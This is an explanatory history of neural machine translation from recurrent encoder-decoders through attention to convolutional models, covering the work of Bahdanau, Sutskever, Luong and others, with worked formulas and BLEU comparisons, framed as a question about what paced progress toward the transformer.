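# From recurrent encoder-decoder models to the transformer, 2014 to 2017, and what set the pace

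## Neural machine translation in 2014, and the question of what took three years

Neural machine translation is translation by a single neural network that learns from examples of human translation. Between September 2014 and June 2017, researchers changed the basic design of that network three times. They began with recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They then added attention, which gives the network a weighted average over all the words of the source sentence each time it writes a word. Some groups later replaced recurrence with convolution, where each layer combines every word with a few of its neighbours. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention in place of both recurrence and convolution. Nearly all of today's large language models descend from it.

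Attention was public from the first month of that period. The step from attention to a network without recurrence looks small, but it took thirty-three months. There are at least three possible explanations, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these networks compute, how long they took to train and how researchers compared them.

### The task and the systems that led in 2014

A translation system takes a sentence in one language and must produce a sentence with the same meaning in another. The two sentences usually differ in length, and word order affects meaning. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) gives the example of "Scientist killed by raging virus" and "Virus killed by raging scientist", which use the same words but mean different things.

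The systems to beat in 2014 were phrase-based. Such a system starts from a phrase table, a list of short source phrases with possible translations and a probability for each, which software extracts from millions of sentences that people have already translated. Given a new English sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up French candidates for each one, tries various orders and scores the results. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, set out the usual score. For a source sentence $x$ and a candidate translation $y$ it is

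$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \phi_n(y, x) + \log Z(x)$$

Each $\phi_n$ is a feature, a number that measures one aspect of the candidate. Some features come from the phrase table, and another comes from a language model trained only on French text, which estimates how plausible the candidate is as French. Engineers tune the weights $w_n$ on held-out sentences to maximize the translations' score on BLEU, the standard automatic measure of quality. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

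This worked well, but each part used little context. A phrase-table entry carries no information about the words outside the phrase. The common language models predicted each word from the few words before it, and Gundersen complains in *A History of Large Language Models* that this simplification destroys context.

The main public contest was the annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) count 143 submitted systems from 23 institutions in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. In the human rankings, which the reference site Machine Translate reproduces, the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based system came first from French to English, but a rule-based system came first from English to Russian.

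At this point, neural networks mostly supplemented statistical translation systems. In a June 2014 paper, Cho and colleagues trained one to score the phrase pairs in an existing phrase table and added that score to the translation system as another feature.

### One network, trained on sentence pairs

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, contrast phrase-based systems, with their many separately tuned parts, with a newer aim: a single large network that reads a sentence and outputs its translation. Most such networks are encoder-decoder models, also called sequence-to-sequence models. The encoder turns the source sentence into numbers. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a character. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary,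 given the source and the tokens so far, and the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training raises the probability that the network gives to translations written by people. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, maximise the average of $\log p(y \mid x)$ over all the sentence pairs in the training set. If the network gives the correct words of a three-word translation probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.1 and its logarithm is about −2.3. Backpropagation calculates which direction to change each weight to bring this logarithm closer to zero, and the training program moves each weight slightly in its direction before taking the next batch of sentences.

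One training signal adjusts every part of the network, so nobody has to build a phrase table or balance a language model against it. When the trained network translates a new sentence, there is no correct answer to feed in, so each word the decoder produces becomes input to the next step, while a procedure called beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial translations. But the whole network has to train at once on all the data, and in 2014 a single run took days, sometimes more than a week.

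### Recurrence and gates

In the 2014 systems both halves were typically recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. Write $x_t$ for the vector of numbers that represents the $t$-th word and $h_t$ for the network's hidden state after that word. Then

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The hidden state is a list of numbers, often a thousand of them, that holds what the network has kept from the sentence so far. The function $f$ has the same weights at every step. The simplest version multiplies $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each entry into a fixed range. Sutskever and colleagues had the decoder work from the encoder's state after the last word, which represented the entire source sentence. That is a lot of information for one vector to hold, and Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* that the quality of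 such translations fell quickly as sentences grew longer.

Plain RNNs also train badly over long distances. Lipton and colleagues explain why with a toy network in which one hidden unit feeds itself through a single weight. Without the squashing function, an input's influence is multiplied by that weight at every step. With a weight of 0.9, about 4% of the influence is left after thirty steps. With 1.1, it has grown roughly seventeenfold. The training signal travels back along the same path, so it also shrinks toward zero or grows very large.

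The long short-term memory unit, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, deals with this by adding a separate store that passes from step to step. In its modern form:

- new store = forget gate × old store + input gate × candidate
- hidden state = output gate × squashed store

The candidate is new content that the unit computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the same two inputs with separate weights. When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the store passes through a step unchanged, and so does the training signal going backward. A forget gate of 0 erases the old contents. The output gate sets how much of the store appears in the hidden state. A network could use these gates to remember that a subject is plural until it reaches the verb.

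Cho and colleagues proposed a simpler unit in June 2014, which researchers now call the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It has two gates and no separate store. The update gate $z$ blends the old state with a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$:

$$h_t = z \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate in the first place. They could get no meaningful result from ordinary units without gates, so for them at least, gating was what made the approach work at all.

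Gates help with memory but don't change the order of the computation. For a 30-word sentence, the network cannot compute $h_{30}$ without $h_{29}$, or $h_{29}$ without $h_{28}$, and so on back to the first word, so it must take thirty steps in order. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip on which researchers train these networks, is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once. It can do this within a step, where multiplying a state of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix takes a million independent multiplications, but it cannot start the second word until it has finished the first. A chip with twice as many arithmetic units may shorten each step, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps. A translation of similar length adds about thirty more steps in the decoder, and backpropagation then goes through all sixty in reverse.

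A recurrent layer processes a sentence in sequential steps, each waiting for the one before, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the sentence's length. The usual remedy is to process many sentences in parallel. Sutskever and colleagues used batches of 128 and doubled their speed by grouping sentences of similar length, so that short ones did not have to wait for a long one to finish. Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long sequences can be batched together. The thirty steps therefore slowed training less than a simple count suggests, and how much less matters to any argument that hardware caused the delay.

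### BLEU, and what a point of it is worth

Almost every comparison between these models uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that dates from 2002. It measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of the machine's $n$-word sequences that match, counting a repeated sequence no more often than a reference contains it. Then

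$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

and researchers multiply the result by 100. The factor $B$ is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by writing only the few words it is sure of. It equals 1 when the machine's text is longer than the reference and $e^{1 - r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ the machine's. Text 10% too short loses about a tenth of its score. A worked example in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research* has precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.2 for sequences of one to four words. Without a brevity penalty that comes to about 42.

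Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* describes scores of 30 to 40 as understandable to good translations and 40 to 50 as high quality. This is a rough guide because scores depend on the languages and the reference translations, so a 28 in German and a 41 in French are not directly comparable.

The WMT 2014 test set has one reference per sentence, so a correct translation in different words loses BLEU points. Lipton and colleagues note that BLEU tracks human judgement across large sets of translations but predicts it poorly for a single sentence. WMT's organisers treat automatic scores as an imperfect substitute for human judgement and make human rankings the official result. Scores also depend on how they are calculated. Sutskever and colleagues scored the best English-French entry of 2014 at 37.0 with their script, while the same output scored 35.8 on the WMT site. Some of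 the advances that papers claimed between 2014 and 2017 are smaller than that gap, so a half-point lead is weak evidence unless the same people scored both systems in the same way.

### The WMT 2014 data

Shared training texts and a shared test made it possible to compare translation systems. The WMT 2014 test sets for English-French and English-German each have 3,003 sentences from news stories. The English sentences average about 24 words in the French set and somewhat fewer in the German set.

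Vaswani and colleagues trained on about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. The German figure matches the total of the corpora in Bojar and colleagues: 1.9 million pairs from the European Parliament, 2.4 million from a web crawl and 0.2 million from news commentary. The French corpora in Bojar and colleagues total about 40.8 million pairs, so the transformer's training set was probably a cleaned version. More than half of those pairs come from one large collection.

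The neural groups of 2014 did not train on all of the English-French data. Sutskever and colleagues used a selected subset of 12 million sentence pairs, a third of what the transformer had. English-French scores from 2014 and 2017 share a test set, but the difference between them reflects more training data as well as a better model. English-German is the cleaner comparison, though its dataset is smaller.

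### The main papers, in order

The table lists papers by the month they first appeared on arXiv, where researchers in this field post work ahead of formal publication. Vaswani and colleagues cite most of the models in between. Google built GNMT, a recurrent translation system, and a mixture-of-experts model. ByteNet (DeepMind), the Extended Neural GPU (Google) and ConvS2S (Facebook) were convolutional. Two more papers used self-attention (attention among the words of a single sequence), or something close to it, for tasks other than translation. They described a reading model from the University of Edinburgh and a Google model for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A Stanford paper on simpler forms of attention also belongs in the list.

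| First posted | Paper or model | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues | Gave the decoder attention over all the encoder's states in place of one fixed vector |
| September 2014 | Cho and colleagues, on the properties of encoder-decoders | Examined how these models handle sentences of different lengths |
| September 2014 | Sutskever and colleagues | Used deep LSTMs for both encoder and decoder, and fed in the source sentence backwards |
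| August 2015 | Stanford attention paper | Scored attention with simple products of vectors |
| January 2016 | Edinburgh reading model | Gave an LSTM attention over its own earlier states |
| June 2016 | Google entailment model | Compared two sentences by attention, without recurrence |
| September 2016 | GNMT | Deepened the recurrent model with attention and engineered it for Google Translate |
| October 2016 | Extended Neural GPU | Replaced attention with convolutions that update the whole sentence at once |
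| October 2016 | ByteNet | Replaced recurrence with convolutions whose windows skip positions to reach further |
| January 2017 | Mixture-of-experts model | Added a layer of many sub-networks, of which only a few run for each token |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S | Combined convolution with attention in every decoder layer |
| June 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues | Dropped recurrence and convolution and kept attention |

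Half of the entries fall in the last ten months. The field may have sped up, although a list like this is biased toward work that later turned out to matter.

### The question, and why forecasters ask it

There are three possible explanations for why the transformer did not appear until June 2017. The first is that the ideas came slowly, because attention within a sentence, doing without recurrence and getting such a network to train well were separate insights that people had to reach more or less in turn. The second is that the ideas were within reach, but progress waited on training runs that took days or weeks and that only a handful of laboratories could afford. The third is that the hardware was not ready, because a transformer on the chips of 2014 would have been too slow, or too small, to show its advantage.

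These overlap, since a faster chip shortens every experiment. But they give different answers to how much faster AI research would go if AI systems supplied far more thinking, or far quicker thinking, than human researchers can, which matters to people who forecast its speed. Translation between 2014 and 2017 is a convenient test because the papers are public, they share a benchmark, and many report their hardware and training time.

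Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spent 22 of the 33 months thinking and 11 waiting for results. Thinking ten times faster would have produced the transformer in about 13 months. With the two figures swapped, it would have taken about 23. If the design had to wait for a chip like the P100, the 2016 GPU on which Vaswani and colleagues trained it, faster thinking before that chip went on sale would have saved almost no time.

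## Recurrent encoder-decoders and the first attention mechanism, 2014 to 2015

In September 2014, groups at the University of Montreal and Google were each trying to translate whole sentences with a single recurrent network. Both compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector before the decoder wrote its first word. The Montreal network translated long sentences badly, while Google's larger one did not. The Montreal group arrived at attention while trying to solve this problem.

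### One vector for the whole sentence

Cho and colleagues had described the Montreal design in June. A GRU encoder goes through the source sentence, and its last hidden state supplies a summary vector $c$. The decoder is another GRU. Its state $s_i$ depends on its previous state, on the word it has just produced and on the summary:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c)$$

The same $c$ goes into every step, so the thousand numbers in it are all that the decoder ever receives about the source.

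In June the group had used this network only to score phrases. Those scores raised Moses, an open-source phrase-based translation system, from 33.30 to 33.87 BLEU on the WMT 2014 English-French test, and adding a neural language model raised it to 34.64. Because phrases are only a few words long, these results did not test how much a vector of that size could hold.

By September, Cho and colleagues had trained the network on full sentence pairs of up to 30 words and used it to translate without another system, with a BLEU score of 13.92. Its scores fell as sentences got longer, whereas Moses tended to score higher on longer sentences. One test sentence was about reconciling "adequate access" to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds, but the network's French translation was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection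 company.

Unknown words do not fully explain this. The network's vocabulary held only the 30,000 most frequent words of each language, and one "unknown" token replaced all others. Long sentences are more likely to contain such words. But on test sentences with no unknown words, the network still scored 27.03 for sentences of 10 to 20 words and 23.45 over all lengths, while Moses scored about 35.5 on both.

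Cho and colleagues thought the vector was probably too small, so the encoder lost some of a sentence's topics to keep others. They also suspected the decoder, because they had tried a different encoder, which merges neighbouring words step by step, and its translations also got worse as sentences got longer. That is weak evidence, because the alternative network scored only 9.97 and had about a third as many training updates.

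The same laboratory tried a workaround that month. Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, cut each sentence into pieces, translated each piece separately and joined the results. To choose the cuts, they scored every possible piece by how confidently one network translated it into French and another translated the French back, then searched for the set of pieces with the highest total score. BLEU rose from 13.92 to 20.86. Cutting at random places gave 16.60, so much of the benefit came from translating shorter pieces. The joined translations kept the clauses in their English order, which is tolerable for French but not for every language, and the joins damaged fluency and punctuation.

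### Google's larger network and the reversed sentence

Sutskever and colleagues kept the fixed-length vector but made it much larger. Their encoder had four LSTM layers of 1,000 units, and each layer passed both its cell state and its hidden state to the decoder, which therefore started from 8,000 numbers. The vocabularies were also larger, at 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. Only 64 million of the network's 384 million weights were in the recurrent layers, and the vocabularies accounted for the rest. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, and each extra layer cut it by nearly 10%.

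They also reversed the word order of the source sentence and left the translation in its normal order, which might help because it puts some words much closer to their translations. Suppose a 30-word sentence has a 30-word translation in the same order. With the source in normal order, each word is 30 steps from its translation. With the source reversed, the encoder reads the first word last, so that word is one step from its translation. The second word is three steps from its translation, and the distance grows to 59 steps for the last word. The average is still 30, but training can start from the very short connections, where the training signal passes almost intact.

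Reversing the word order of the source sentences lowered perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7 and raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues said they had no complete explanation. They had expected the start of each translation to improve at the expense of its end, but long sentences improved as well.

The beam search extended each of $B$ partial translations with every word in the vocabulary and kept only the best $B$. With a beam of 12 and 80,000 words, it compared 960,000 candidates at each step. A partial translation left the beam when the network added an end-of-sentence marker to it. Most of the benefit came from widening the beam from 1 to 2, which raised the BLEU score of five combined networks from 33.00 to 34.50. A beam of 12 raised it only to 34.81.

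The paper's best-known score, 34.8, came from an ensemble. The ensemble combined the predictions of five networks at every step, and the networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training batches. One such network scored 30.59. The ensemble beat the phrase-based baseline of 33.30, which no purely neural system had done on a large translation task, but it was still about two points behind the best WMT 2014 entry. Using the ensemble to re-rank the baseline's 1,000 candidate translations for each sentence raised the score to 36.5.

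### Why only one group saw a fall on long sentences

Sutskever and colleagues found no loss of quality on sentences of fewer than 35 words and only a minor loss on the longest. They credited this to reversing the word order of the source sentences, and they suspected that the Montreal group could have had similar gains "by simply training their networks on reversed source sentences."

Reversal probably explains only part of the difference. Google's network without it already scored 26.17, almost twice the Montreal figure, and it differed from the Montreal network in depth, vector size, vocabulary and the length of its training sentences. Raising the limit on training sentences from 30 words to 50 took Montreal's plain encoder-decoder from 13.93 to 17.82, and extra layers lowered Google's perplexity. But each group ran these tests on its own network, so they don't show how much each factor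 contributed to the gap between the two. A year later a Stanford group added reversal to a four-layer LSTM for English-German and gained 1.3 points, compared with Google's 4.4 for English-French. The gain may have been smaller because German word order differs more from English than French word order does, and reversal brings the opening words of the two sentences together only if the translation opens with the same words.

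A larger vector lets an encoder-decoder handle longer sentences, but quality still drops once sentences get long enough. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compares several systems by sentence length on the English-French task. A deeper encoder-decoder without attention beat the four-layer network of 2014 at nearly all lengths, but its quality fell on long sentences, where the same group's model with attention did better. The model with attention kept its quality even above 70 words.

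### Attention, step by step

Bahdanau and colleagues thought the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck, so they removed it. Their encoder keeps one vector for each source word, and the decoder receives a new weighted sum of those vectors for each word it produces.

The encoder has two GRUs, one that processes the sentence from left to right and one that processes it from right to left. For the source word at position $j$, the network concatenates their hidden states into an annotation $h_j$ of 2,000 numbers. Half of these reflect the words up to $j$, and the rest reflect the words from $j$ onwards. Recurrent states reflect recent words most strongly, so $h_j$ mostly describes word $j$ and its neighbours.

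Suppose the decoder is about to produce word $i$ of the translation and its current state is $s_{i-1}$. A small network scores how well each annotation fits that state:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ bring the two vectors to a common size, tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1, and the vector $v$ reduces the result to a single number. Training sets all three. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

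$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The context vector is the average of the annotations under those weights:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The decoder then computes its next state as before, with $c_i$ in place of $c$:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The decoder's formula differs from that of the Montreal encoder-decoder only in the subscript on $c_i$. If $c_i$ were always the encoder's last left-to-right state, the two models would be the same.

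In a three-word example, the source is "the black cat" and the translation is "le chat noir". Each annotation has two numbers instead of 2,000: (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "black" and (2, 1) for "cat". After the decoder has written "le", the scores for the next word are 1 for "the", 2 for "black" and 4 for "cat".

| Source word | Annotation | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |
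| black | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| cat | (2, 1) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |

The exponentials add up to 64.71, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The context vector is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.844 × (2, 1), or about (1.73, 0.96). This is close to the annotation for "cat", so "chat" becomes a likely next word. At the next step the decoder's state is different, and the scores might be 0, 4 and 2. The weights are then 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117, and the context vector is about (0.25, 0.98), close to the annotation for "black". The largest weight has moved back from "cat" to "black", as French word order requires.

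The training data doesn't mark which English word goes with which French word. Every operation is smooth, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change in any score would have changed the probability of the correct translation, and training adjusts $v$, $W$ and $U$ along with the other parameters. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for a few sentences and found mostly a diagonal band with sensible exceptions, since English and French have similar word order. In "European Economic Area", the weight jumped to "Area" to produce "zone", then moved back one word at a time. Spreading the weight over several words also helps in cases like translating "the man" as "l'homme", where the network has to take "man" into account to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'".

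The attention mechanism must compute one score for every pair of source and target words, or 900 for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation. Bahdanau and colleagues did not think this a severe drawback for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but they warned that it might limit the method on other tasks.

### What the experiment found

The experiment compared two designs on English-French, a plain encoder-decoder and the same kind of network with attention. The group trained each design once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, for about the same time, and then trained the better attention model for longer, until its score on held-out data stopped rising. These are the BLEU scores on the WMT 2014 test set:

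| Model | Longest training sentence | All sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Encoder-decoder | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added about nine points for the models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. If anything, the comparison understated the benefit, because each update took longer with attention. In the same time, the attention model completed 288,000 updates and the plain one 600,000. The attention model trained on short sentences also beat the plain model trained on longer ones, 21.50 to 17.82.

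The last column covers only test sentences whose source and reference translation contain no words outside the 30,000-word vocabularies. For that column, the group also barred the networks from producing the unknown token. Moses, which has no such vocabulary limit, scores 2.3 points higher there than on the full test. The best attention model gains almost eight points and beats Moses by half a point, even though Moses had an extra 418 million words of French text for its language model. These results suggest that missing words caused most of the attention model's deficit on the full test. But the lead is small, and sentences made up entirely of common words are not a fair sample of news.

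With attention, the scores held up even on sentences of 50 words or more. Bahdanau and colleagues give an example sentence that defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The model without attention began well but then wrote that the right depended on the doctor's state of health. The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

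Later tests on longer sentences found a limit. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that an English-Spanish system with attention did better than a phrase-based one overall but worse on sentences of 60 or more subword tokens. Above 80 tokens, its quality was much lower because its translations stopped too early, at 86% of the proper length.

In September 2014, Google's best single network without attention outscored the best attention model. It read source sentences in reverse and scored 30.59 BLEU, about two points higher, and Sutskever and colleagues printed both figures in the same table. Google's model had a larger vocabulary and was much bigger, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of attention itself. But a reader who wanted the best translations that autumn had some reason to copy Google's approach.

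### How the Montreal group found it

Ten years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an email in which Bahdanau described how he came up with attention. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and disliked cramming a sentence into one vector. He first planned a model with two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, in which training would sum over all the paths the cursors could take. With five weeks of the internship left, he judged this too hard to build.

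Bahdanau tried a cruder method that moved the source and target cursors in step, and it worked to some extent. Then he realized that the decoder could learn where to put the cursor in the source. He recalled translation exercises at school, in which his eyes went back and forth between the two texts. He wrote the search as a softmax followed by a weighted average, and it worked on the first try. He called the model RNNsearch, and by his account Bengio added the word "attention" in the last revisions.

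Kyunghyun Cho gave his own account in a 2026 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. When he arrived in Montreal in August 2013, Bengio offered him a choice of topics that included machine translation, which Cho knew nothing about. He worked on it with several visiting students. Adding gates to the network made training much easier, but then the group got stuck. Meanwhile, Google came up with a very similar idea and implemented it much better, using eight GPUs where Montreal had one. Cho thought that a university couldn't compete on data or computing power, so it had to compete on better algorithms.

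One morning Bahdanau came in and sketched attention on paper. Cho said he could tell about halfway through that it was going to work, and that he never mentioned his own idea, which he had brought in that morning. Three or four days later they had a working version.

The two accounts are reasonably consistent, but both were recalled a decade or more later, and people tend to remember successes as quicker and smoother than they were. If the accounts are right, the key experiment took days, after a year spent making recurrent translation work well enough for its weakness on long sentences to stand out.

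### The same idea elsewhere within weeks

One precursor of attention was a network Alex Graves built in 2013 to generate handwriting from text. It used a moving set of weights over the characters to determine which one to draw next. Bahdanau and colleagues cite this work and note that its weights could only move forward along the text, which suits handwriting but would be a severe limitation in translation, where word order changes.

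In October 2014 Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at Google DeepMind posted a paper on the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory. Fleuret reproduces the design in *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*. A controller network receives inputs, produces outputs, and reads from and writes to the memory, a matrix of numbers, through components called heads. To read, the controller produces a query vector. The machine compares the query with every row of the matrix, passes the similarities through a softmax and returns the weighted average of the rows. The Montreal model used almost the same arithmetic, with annotations in place of memory rows. But the DeepMind group wanted a network that could learn simple algorithms, such as copying and sorting a list.

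Memory Networks, which Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes at Facebook posted the same month, answered questions about short texts. The system stored each sentence as a separate entry, scored all entries against the question and picked the best match. Because it picked a match instead of averaging the entries, the training data had to indicate which sentences mattered. A 2015 version used soft weights to average the entries.

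In his email, Bahdanau describes the Montreal work as independent of both. Three groups reached related mechanisms within about seven weeks, which suggests that the field was ready for the idea in 2014. All three could already draw on Graves's handwriting paper, which had been public for a year.

### Simpler scores and smaller windows

Luong, Pham and Manning published the first systematic comparison of attention designs for translation, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, in August 2015, almost a year after the Montreal paper. They wrote that they knew of no other work exploring such designs since then. At Stanford, they trained four-layer LSTMs on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, with vocabularies of 50,000 words.

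They tried simpler ways to score a decoder state $h_t$ against an encoder state $\bar{h}_s$. The "dot" score, $h_t^\top \bar{h}_s$, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, with no weights of its own. In the three-word example, a decoder state of (1, 2) gives the scores in the table: 1 for "the", 2 for "black" and 4 for "cat". The "general" score, $h_t^\top W_a \bar{h}_s$, puts a learned matrix between the vectors. A "concat" score resembled the Montreal formula, and a "location" score used only the decoder state.

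Luong and colleagues also distinguished global attention, which averages over every source word, from local attention, which averages over a window. In the better local version, the network predicts a position in the source sentence and averages over only the words within ten places of it, with weights that taper off towards the edges. Local attention was meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts such as paragraphs.

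They then built up a system one piece at a time and scored each stage on the WMT 2014 test:

| System | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer LSTM encoder-decoder | 11.3 | |
| Source sentence reversed | 12.6 | +1.3 |
| Dropout added | 14.0 | +1.4 |
| Global attention added (location score) | 16.8 | +2.8 |
| Input feeding added | 18.1 | +1.3 |
| Local attention in place of global (general score) | 19.0 | +0.9 |
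| Unknown words replaced | 20.9 | +1.9 |
| Ensemble of eight models | 23.0 | +2.1 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Input feeding passes the result of attention at one decoding step into the next, which gives the decoder some record of which source words it has already covered.

The paper's main result is a gain of 5.0 BLEU points over systems without attention, from 14.0 to 19.0. Attention alone accounts for 2.8 of those points, using the location score, the crudest one. That was still the largest single gain in the table, and the baseline already reversed the source sentences. Another 1.3 points came from input feeding, which Luong and colleagues say could also help models without attention. The final ensemble beat both the phrase-based winner of WMT 2014, at 20.7, and the best earlier neural system,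 at 21.6.

The comparison of scoring functions was less conclusive. With global attention, the dot score reached 18.6, location 18.1 and general 17.3, but general did best with local attention. The concat score performed poorly, possibly because of a shortcut in the implementation. Two attempts to combine the dot score with the simplest local window also did badly. Luong and colleagues say limited resources kept them from running all the combinations. The gaps are so small that a second run of each model might have changed the order.

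Attention also helps replace unknown words. When the network outputs the unknown token, the weights indicate which source word it was translating, and a program can substitute a dictionary translation or copy the word across. This added 1.9 points to the model with the dot score but only 1.2 to the one with the location score, whose weights matched words less accurately. Attention improved the translation of names even without this replacement. For "Orlando Bloom and Miranda Kerr", the model without attention wrote "Orlando Bloom und Lucas Miranda", inventing a plausible name that is not in the source. The best attention model got both names right.

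The Stanford design also changed the order of computation. Bahdanau's decoder needs the context vector to compute its next state, so attention and recurrence alternate word by word. The basic Stanford decoder computes its state first and applies attention afterward. During training, when the correct translation is already available, it can run the recurrent layers to the end of the sentence and then compute the dot scores for all pairs of words in one matrix multiplication, the kind of work a GPU does fastest. Input feeding gives up that advantage because each step has to wait for the previous step's attention, but it raised the score by 1.3 points, and Luong and colleagues kept it. Even without input feeding, the LSTM layers still needed one sequential step for every word.

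## Convolutional translation models, 2015 to 2017

At the end of 2015, the best translation networks used attention, but recurrent layers still processed both the source sentence and the translation, one step per word. Over the next year and a half, groups at Google and Facebook tried to remove those steps by replacing recurrence with convolution, the core operation in image-recognition networks.

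### Convolution over text

A convolutional layer computes a new vector for each word from the old vectors of that word and its neighbours. The number of words it combines is the kernel width, $k$. With a width of 3, the vector for word $i$ at layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = v\left(W^l\,[h_{i-1}^{l-1};\, h_i^{l-1};\, h_{i+1}^{l-1}] + b^l\right)$$

The brackets join the three old vectors end to end, $W^l$ and $b^l$ are learned parameters, and $v$ is a non-linear function such as tanh. In "the black cat sat down", the first layer's vector for "cat" depends on "black", "cat" and "sat". The weights are the same at every position, and no vector depends on another vector in the same layer, so a GPU can compute the whole layer at once.

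A second layer of width 3 works on the outputs of the first, so its vector for "cat" depends on all five words. The span of input words that can affect one output is the output's receptive field. Each plain layer widens it by $k-1$, and $L$ layers give

$$1 + L(k-1)$$

Two words 30 positions apart span 31 positions. At width 3 that takes 15 layers, since 1 + 15 × 2 = 31.

Dilation widens the receptive field faster by skipping positions. A kernel of width 3 with a dilation of 4 combines a word with the words four places before and after it. Its layer adds 8 positions to the field instead of 2, with no more weights than a plain kernel. Four layers with dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give a field of 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 positions.

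| Kernel | Layers for words 30 apart | Layers for words 60 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Width 3, plain | 15 | 30 |
| Width 5, plain | 8 | 15 |
| Width 7, plain | 5 | 10 |
| Width 3, dilation doubling each layer | 4 | 5 |

These counts are the number of layers needed for one vector to depend on both words. In an encoder, where the windows extend in both directions, that vector belongs to the word halfway between them. The last word's vector depends on the first word only after 30 plain layers or five dilated ones.

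To connect two words, a network with plain kernels needs a number of layers proportional to the distance between them, while one with dilated kernels needs a number proportional to the logarithm of that distance. But the number of layers in a given network doesn't change with sentence length, so a 15-layer encoder takes 15 sequential steps whether the sentence has 30 words or 80.

The decoder needs masked convolutions, which cover only the current and earlier words. During training it has the whole correct translation as input, and an ordinary window around word $i$ would include word $i+1$, the word it is supposed to predict. With masking, a GPU can train on every word of the translation at once, but the trained network still has to write a new translation one word at a time.

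### The Neural GPU, from binary arithmetic to French

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, both at Google Brain, wanted a network that could learn procedures such as long multiplication from examples, rather than translate. They thought the Neural Turing Machine was hard to train because it worked through so many steps in order.

The Neural GPU first writes the entire input into a grid of vectors, then updates every cell at once with a GRU that uses convolutions in place of matrix multiplications. For a sequence of $n$ symbols, it applies its two layers $n$ times and then reads all the output symbols together from one edge of the grid. Each update is parallel, but the number of updates still grows with the length of the input, so the design only partly avoids the sequential computation of recurrent networks.

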